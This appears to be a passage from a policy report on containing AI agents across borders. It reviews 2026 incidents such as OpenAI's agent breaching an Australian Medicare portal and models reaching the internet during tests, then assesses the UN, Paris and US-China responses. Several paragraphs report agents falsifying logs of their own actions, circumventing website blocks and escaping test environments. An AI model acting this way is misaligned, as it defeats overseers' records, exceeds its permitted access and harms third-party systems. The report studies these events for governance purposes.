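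The inspector would also have to treat the logs with caution. Agents had looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. In the water company example, the duty officer relied partly on the cloud company's records to issue the order. Records that an agent could not access would be much better evidence.

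### Anthropic's test

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Anthropic's model also reached the internet during testing. Anthropic is based in San Francisco and was running the test, so its staff were best placed to end it, and American courts to compel them to do so.

European officials knew much less about the incident. Anthropic disclosed it in the summer, but in October the European Commission was still asking whether either company's agents had hit organisations in the EU. A government can hardly ask the United States for an urgent shutdown if it does not know whether its own companies were among the victims. As with Hugging Face, the first problem was this lack of information. The EU then also faced a dispute about its legal authority, because the model was in a test.

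### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident is the closest to the water company example, with a developer in one country and a public body in another. On 18 June OpenAI's researchers asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described what followed in *Press conference* (2026). The agent was already allowed to use the internet, so it did not need to escape. When websites repeatedly blocked it, it looked for ways around the blocks.

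The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

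| Australian date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and inform the national cyber security centre |
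| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Albanese speaks to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and tells the public |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took almost eight weeks to find the breach and at least four more to report it. Albanese complained to Altman about both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. But the Australian government then took another nine days to tell its own AI experts, three times as long as the 72-hour order in the hour-by-hour example would have lasted.

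No one had to stop the agent, since OpenAI found no sign that it had kept any access to the portal. If it had still been active, Australia could have taken the portal offline but could not have shut down the model. The duty to warn established in the *Corfu Channel* case would have helped little, because it binds governments, and here a company had the knowledge. A containment treaty would need a reporting duty for developers and a contact in every member state who is available day and night.

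### What the incidents have in common

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's test | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's home state | United States | United States | United States |
| Victim | An American company with an office in Paris | Three outside organisations | An Australian government agency |
| Who told the public | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic | The Australian government |
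| Who could stop the agents | Hugging Face on its own systems, OpenAI at the source | Anthropic | OpenAI, but the breach was over before it noticed |
| Who could compel the developer | American courts | American courts | American courts; Australia only within its own territory |
| Main cause of failure | Knowledge | Knowledge, then a dispute over legal authority | Knowledge, then legal authority |

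The developers shut down their own systems once they understood the problem, so a lack of physical access did not decide any of these cases. An unwilling home state did not decide them either, since no foreign government is known to have asked the US government to stop an agent while it was running. The US government therefore never had to choose between an ally and one of its leading companies. The incidents are weak evidence of how enforcement would work against a developer that denies responsibility or an agent that keeps copying itself to new machines.

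Companies' own reports are a poor guide to how often agents break into other systems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and a company that searches less will have less to report. METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

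### Australia looks for an offence

Albanese asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed a crime and whether to involve the federal police. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would examine whether Australia could charge OpenAI itself. Australia probably had jurisdiction to prescribe, since its computer-crime law can cover acts abroad that have results in Australia. Intent is the harder problem, because the basic offence of unauthorised access requires someone who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. OpenAI says the breach was unintentional, and its researchers had asked only for information about spending.

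By 29 September OpenAI had apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The prime minister's department (PM&C) led a rapid review with the government's cyber security and AI bodies. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's first notification inadequate in timing and method. It also found that Australia's procedures suited malicious hacking but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this.

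On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. One is to consider making developers report AI safety incidents by a deadline. The recommendations also include options for a "failure to prevent" offence, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) explains. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty for lacking adequate procedures to prevent bribery by people working for it. With a similar offence for AI, prosecutors would not have to prove that somebody at OpenAI wanted the agent to enter the portal. But the recommendations created no new duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. Information Age expects AI safety legislation in 2027.

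The review also recommends that Australia encourage frontier developers to carry out research, training and safety work in the country, to "maximise leverage" over them. This would make Australia a territorial state, with machines and staff that its officials could reach. However, a developer could run its riskiest tests elsewhere, and a government that had worked hard to attract a data centre might hesitate to raid it.

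### Does the EU's research exemption cover the tests?

The European Commission had stronger powers than Australia but had held them only since 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave its AI Office documents voluntarily. The office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said its first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiry on 14 October.

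On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI has an especially good argument about its research model, which it never planned to sell. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI could argue that this exception is meant for deliberate trials, and that nobody had planned to test the model on Hugging Face.

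People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this view some support, since it requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would add very little if the exemption covered everything that happens before a sale. Opponents of this view can answer that Article 55 applies only to models the Act covers, and that the exemption determines which models those are.

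The Commission may have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling the model in Europe in July, the hacking test involved an existing product, and the Commission would not need to win the argument about internal use. OpenAI could reply that the tested version lacked the safeguards customers get, and that the research model drove the attack. The case against Anthropic would depend on which model it was testing and whether that model was on sale.

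The timing may also cause a dispute, because the attack on Hugging Face took place three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The duties had applied since August 2025, so the Commission would probably say that it was using its new powers to enforce existing duties. That argument seems reasonable, but either company might ask a court to decide.

The Commission's case looks stronger for a model already on sale than for a research model that stays in the laboratory, although OpenAI's research model was more dangerous than the one it was selling. A win would let the Commission press for safer testing in future, but it would not have contained the agents in July. OpenAI had stopped its research model more than two months before the inquiry became public.

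### The home state's authorities

American authorities can reach OpenAI's offices and staff, but they also acted late. California sued the company on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the court agrees, an affected foreign state that accused the United States of neglecting its due diligence duty could cite the finding to show that the harm was foreseeable.

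The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, began an inquiry in the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. The FTC can enforce such demands in American courts, which puts it in a much stronger position than the Greek regulator, whose letter Clearview would not collect.

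The FTC's inquiry is about unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC can examine whether a company misled its customers about safety, but that only indirectly addresses whether a hacking test should continue. California's case, as reported, concerns an attack on an American company. Neither action is good evidence of how far American authorities would go to help a foreign victim, especially if the developer refused to cooperate.

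### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI twice paused some of its work without being ordered to. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in parts of its reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In a November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said its frontier training now runs without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

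A sceptic could use this to argue against compulsory orders. OpenAI gave up valuable computing time without needing any foreign government's consent, wherever its machines were. It also knew about the September problem before any regulator could have investigated it. If reporting an incident might lead to a forced shutdown, some companies would look less hard for incidents or describe them more vaguely. METR's worry about discouraging future invitations suggests that this is a real drawback of compulsory orders.

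Events earlier in the summer support the opposite view. OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue in June and restarted it in July while the agents still had a way out. OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Another model still got onto the internet within about a month of the August pause.

OpenAI also decided what to pause and when its repairs were good enough. A condition like the one at Dounreay, where the operator had to report its repairs before restarting, would have given someone outside OpenAI time before 7 July to ask whether the agents had another way out. The condition would also have applied to every developer under the same regulator. A voluntary pause leaves competitors free to continue, so a longer pause puts the company at a greater disadvantage, and a company in a close race may be tempted to keep it short.

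The 35-second system makes a legal order more practical. If American law required OpenAI to obey an authorised official, the company could stop a job on its own machines almost as soon as the official called. The official would still need to know which job to stop, and the system would not help with weights already copied elsewhere.

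## September to December 2026: what governments agreed and refused

Between September and December 2026, governments met repeatedly to discuss the dangers that the summer's escaped agents had exposed. They agreed to share more information and work towards common tests, but not to admit foreign inspectors or obey an outside order to contain a model. OpenAI now has a system for quickly halting jobs on its own machines, but no foreign or international official has the authority to order the company to use it.

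### The American position in 2025

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records that Secretary-General António Guterres warned in 2023 about hate speech and disinformation. By September 2026 he was listing runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality.

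South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired another Council debate on 24 September 2025. Members disagreed about whether to centralise the rules or leave them to each country, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to centralise control of AI. The day before, however, President Trump had promised to lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system.

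### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the first Council meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

France argued that AI is a matter for the UN Security Council because it gives more people access to expert knowledge that they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. This argument could support a finding that AI threatens international peace, which the Council would need before using its strongest powers. It mainly concerns people who misuse AI, rather than agents that escape by accident. But the Council has acted without a human culprit before, when it declared the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa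 a threat to international peace and security.

The Council heard from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, and from the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei also proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons and a system for states to verify each other's commitments. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their AI agents do.

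*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for licensing frontier AI. A licence comes closest to a containment power, because the body that grants it can also refuse or withdraw it. Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to keep going. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he told the Council.

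Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). This complicates the case for withdrawing models, because a broad containment order could take away the tools that victims of an attack need to stop it.

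The permanent members disagreed about who should govern AI. France's foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism, according to Xinhua. Britain's foreign secretary emphasised safety, transparency from companies and better preparation for accidents. Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's representative wanted humans to keep control of AI but thought each state should decide how. He also wanted any international talks to be between governments and by consensus.

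China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, but also for every country to be free to choose its own AI technology.

The meeting was a briefing, so it created no obligations. It also made a binding resolution look unlikely, because the United States and Russia both prefer national control and can veto a resolution. China could support a larger UN role and still veto an order against a Chinese company.

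### The Call for Control

Two days before the Council met, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text. The first 22 signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

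*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the next day the Dutch government published a call from 21 countries and the Commission. This appears to be the same statement as the Finnish version, which was open for other leaders to join, so the extra country probably signed late.

The signatories asked companies to adopt safety procedures that include mandatory pre-release testing and give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when an AI model crosses a capability threshold.

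The signatories addressed the word "mandatory" to companies, and no government promised to put the tests into law, so the word has little legal force. Testing before release would also come too late for some dangers, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test. The proposed institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model but would have no power to stop it. Someone would also have to decide when a model had crossed a threshold, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

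The statement still goes further than earlier Council debates because leaders from several continents asked for a new institution and named some of its tasks. One of those leaders, Anthony Albanese of Australia, had a recent reason to sign, since two days before the statement came out his office had learned of OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal.

The United States and China did not sign. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) questions whether global rules can work without them. Britain, France and Japan were not among the first signatories either.

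### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then held a three-day summit in Washington. On 26 September their governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

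Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might suspect an attack by the US government. In a quick call, the two governments could establish that the agent had escaped from a test, and Washington could get the information it needed to find the developer and ask it to stop. The channel also connects the two governments that can compel most of the leading developers.

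The US and Chinese governments have published few details about their planned AI safety channel. They have not said publicly what counts as an incident, how quickly one must warn the other, or who would answer the call. The White House told CBS News that Trump and Xi also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

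A channel also works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. It is unclear whether the November dialogue on AI took place.

In the water company example, this channel would help D only if D were the United States or China. Any other country would have to hope that one of them passed on a warning. Neither government agreed to accept inspectors or to stop a model at the other's request.

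Trump also made an agreement with AI executives in September. Because it is between the American president and companies, it gives foreign governments no right to inspect a developer or have a model shut down. It might still help the US government reach the right people in an emergency.

### Paris: a promise to build an off switch

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. France published the declaration that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published it the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026).

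The most important promise for containment came from the developers, who committed to build ways to shut down AI models within their control, including during training and internal use. It covers models that the EU's AI Act may miss, and it would make a future containment order easier to carry out.

However, the developers still decide whether to use the off switch. They did not promise to use it at a government's request, and the declaration sets no test for when a model is dangerous enough to require it. The phrase "within their control" also excludes weights that others have downloaded or stolen. The signatories acknowledged the related problem of users removing a model's safeguards but promised no specific remedy.

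The signatories also committed to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and gather them in a shared public collection. This would help a country like Australia, which cannot test every foreign model itself. But sensitive results, which may matter most in an emergency, could stay secret.

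Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A developer could cite those conditions to refuse an evaluator, but could not use them to refuse an inspector with powers like Euratom's.

The commitments on incidents are weaker. The signatories called rapid alert systems essential, but on sharing information about serious incidents, they only recognised the value of stronger arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration contains no deadline for a warning and no list of officials to call. A company could delay a warning for weeks, as OpenAI did with Australia, without clearly breaking its commitments.

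In two other passages that could matter later, governments recognised the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and promised secure channels for employees and others who report serious risks. Like the defectors from Iraq's weapons programmes, these people could be among the few sources of evidence that a developer does not control.

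The declaration is political and has no penalties. Its supporters can reasonably argue that this is why the companies signed, and that a public promise gives journalists, investors and regulators something to check. But Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The US and Chinese governments did not sign either, so the two main home states took on no duty to make their companies keep the promises.

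Some of the governments have continued to work together in smaller groups. Three days after Paris, Britain and Norway announced closer cooperation on AI security, computing, defence and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### A one-year deadline from Bridgetown

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to create within a year a global framework for AI safety with independent oversight (Euronews, *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial*, 24 November 2026).

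Independent oversight would let someone other than a developer and its home state check what the developer was doing, which would fill a gap the Paris signatories left. However, the UN Secretary-General cannot create an oversight body or oblige governments to negotiate one. He can bring a threat to peace to the Security Council's attention under Article 99 of the UN Charter, but the permanent members would still have their vetoes.

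Governments could agree on another political declaration within a year, but a treaty would be much harder. Even the IAEA, which cannot close a nuclear plant, took more than three and a half years to set up. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, before the deadline, so his successor would have to take up the request.

### The case against central control

The United States can argue that national authorities hold the real power over frontier AI developers. American courts and police can reach most of the leading ones, and no international body could stop those developers without American help. Such a body would first have to gather evidence and persuade its members, while an American official could call a developer directly.

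A mistaken shutdown would also hurt some countries more than others. A country with no frontier developer could vote to halt a training run and lose little, while the United States might lose its lead over China. Rivals could also abuse the body's powers, as Trager and colleagues warn. Slowing AI would harm others too, by delaying new medicines and better defences against hackers.

This argument is weak because it depends on national control already existing. Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulations, according to Chronicle.lu, and no federal AI measure expressly lets an official halt training. If the US government wants other countries to rely on American enforcement, it needs to give an American official the power to enforce. A duty to act on credible warnings from abroad would make its position much stronger.

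### China's case for the UN

China's best argument is that a dangerous model can run in any country with enough computers. A group of friendly states would have no authority over a copy of the weights in a country outside the group, whereas nearly every country belongs to the UN. Fu also told the Council that exclusive blocs would split technical standards and produce incompatible systems, which he considers itself a security risk. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and wealthy people, according to Xinhua, and asked for more representation for developing countries.

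China has an interest in this argument. Fu's objections to technological barriers and to an overly broad idea of national security, which he repeated in the Council on 24 November, would also apply to American restrictions on chip exports. The argument could still be right, since countries without access to chips or models have less reason to join a safety agreement.

It is less clear how much authority China would give the UN over its own developers. In the November debate, Fu opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). A government could cite that principle to keep inspectors out of its data centres.

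China has also promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Fu called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, described it to the Council as an open platform, and invited more countries to join. Such a platform can help members agree on standards, but they would have to give it new powers before it could inspect a developer or order a shutdown.

### The case for a voice for smaller states

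Støre compared AI to the arms industry in an interview with a Norwegian news agency, published in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He said governments would step in if three heads of weapons companies said they were losing control of what they made. The comparison best supports national action, since governments normally regulate the weapons companies on their own soil. Norway has no frontier developer to regulate, so it needs other governments to act.

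Smaller states can also argue that it is unfair for their hospitals, power grids and water companies to be exposed to decisions made in San Francisco or Beijing by officials their voters cannot remove. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly agrees. He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The International Law Commission's articles already support a right for threatened states to be consulted about dangerous activities across the border.

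A right to speak would not let these states stop a model, and the American objection to countries voting on risks they do not pay for still applies. One compromise would let any affected state trigger an urgent investigation but require a broader vote for a long shutdown.

The states behind the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration also have more leverage than they used in either text. The Netherlands, which signed both, could withhold its chip-making machines. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the Call, is hosting a large data-centre project with American companies. Such countries could agree to suspend new equipment or computing services when a developer ignores a serious warning, but that would expose them to American retaliation.

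### What changed in a year

| Step | Legal force | Notification | Evaluation | Inspection | Binding orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council meeting, 23 September | Briefing without a decision | All four outside speakers asked for better reporting | Some speakers asked for common standards | No power created | None |
| Call for Control, 21 September | Political statement | Governments should share reports of serious incidents | Companies should test models and admit independent evaluators | A possible future institution could enable verification | None; the institution could convene states |
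| US-China channel, 26 September | Announced agreement with few public details | Between the two governments | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Political declaration | Signatories support sharing, but set no deadline | Common framework and publication of non-sensitive results | Independent evaluation "as appropriate", with no right of entry | None; developers keep control of shutdowns |
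| Bridgetown request, 23 November | Request to governments | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation | Independent oversight, with powers still to be agreed | None created |

The American position changed little despite the meetings. In September 2025 Kratsios rejected central control of AI, and a year later he warned the Council against moving towards it. The new channel with China is compatible with both statements because it gives no authority to an international body. The United States has accepted that it may need to talk to a rival about an AI emergency, but not that anyone else may decide what an American developer must do.

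Other governments went further. The request for a new institution is better evidence of commitment than the number of speeches that mentioned AI, although its supporters agreed only to explore the idea. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation, but leaders may mention AI to attract investment or ask for access to it.

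The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the coalitions, the US-China channel and the UN's own processes might eventually converge. They seem most likely to converge on incident reporting, because the United States and China have accepted it between themselves and the companies have publicly asked for it. Shared reporting rules would not require anyone to accept foreign inspectors. With a short deadline, they could have let Australia learn of the Medicare breach within days of OpenAI discovering it.
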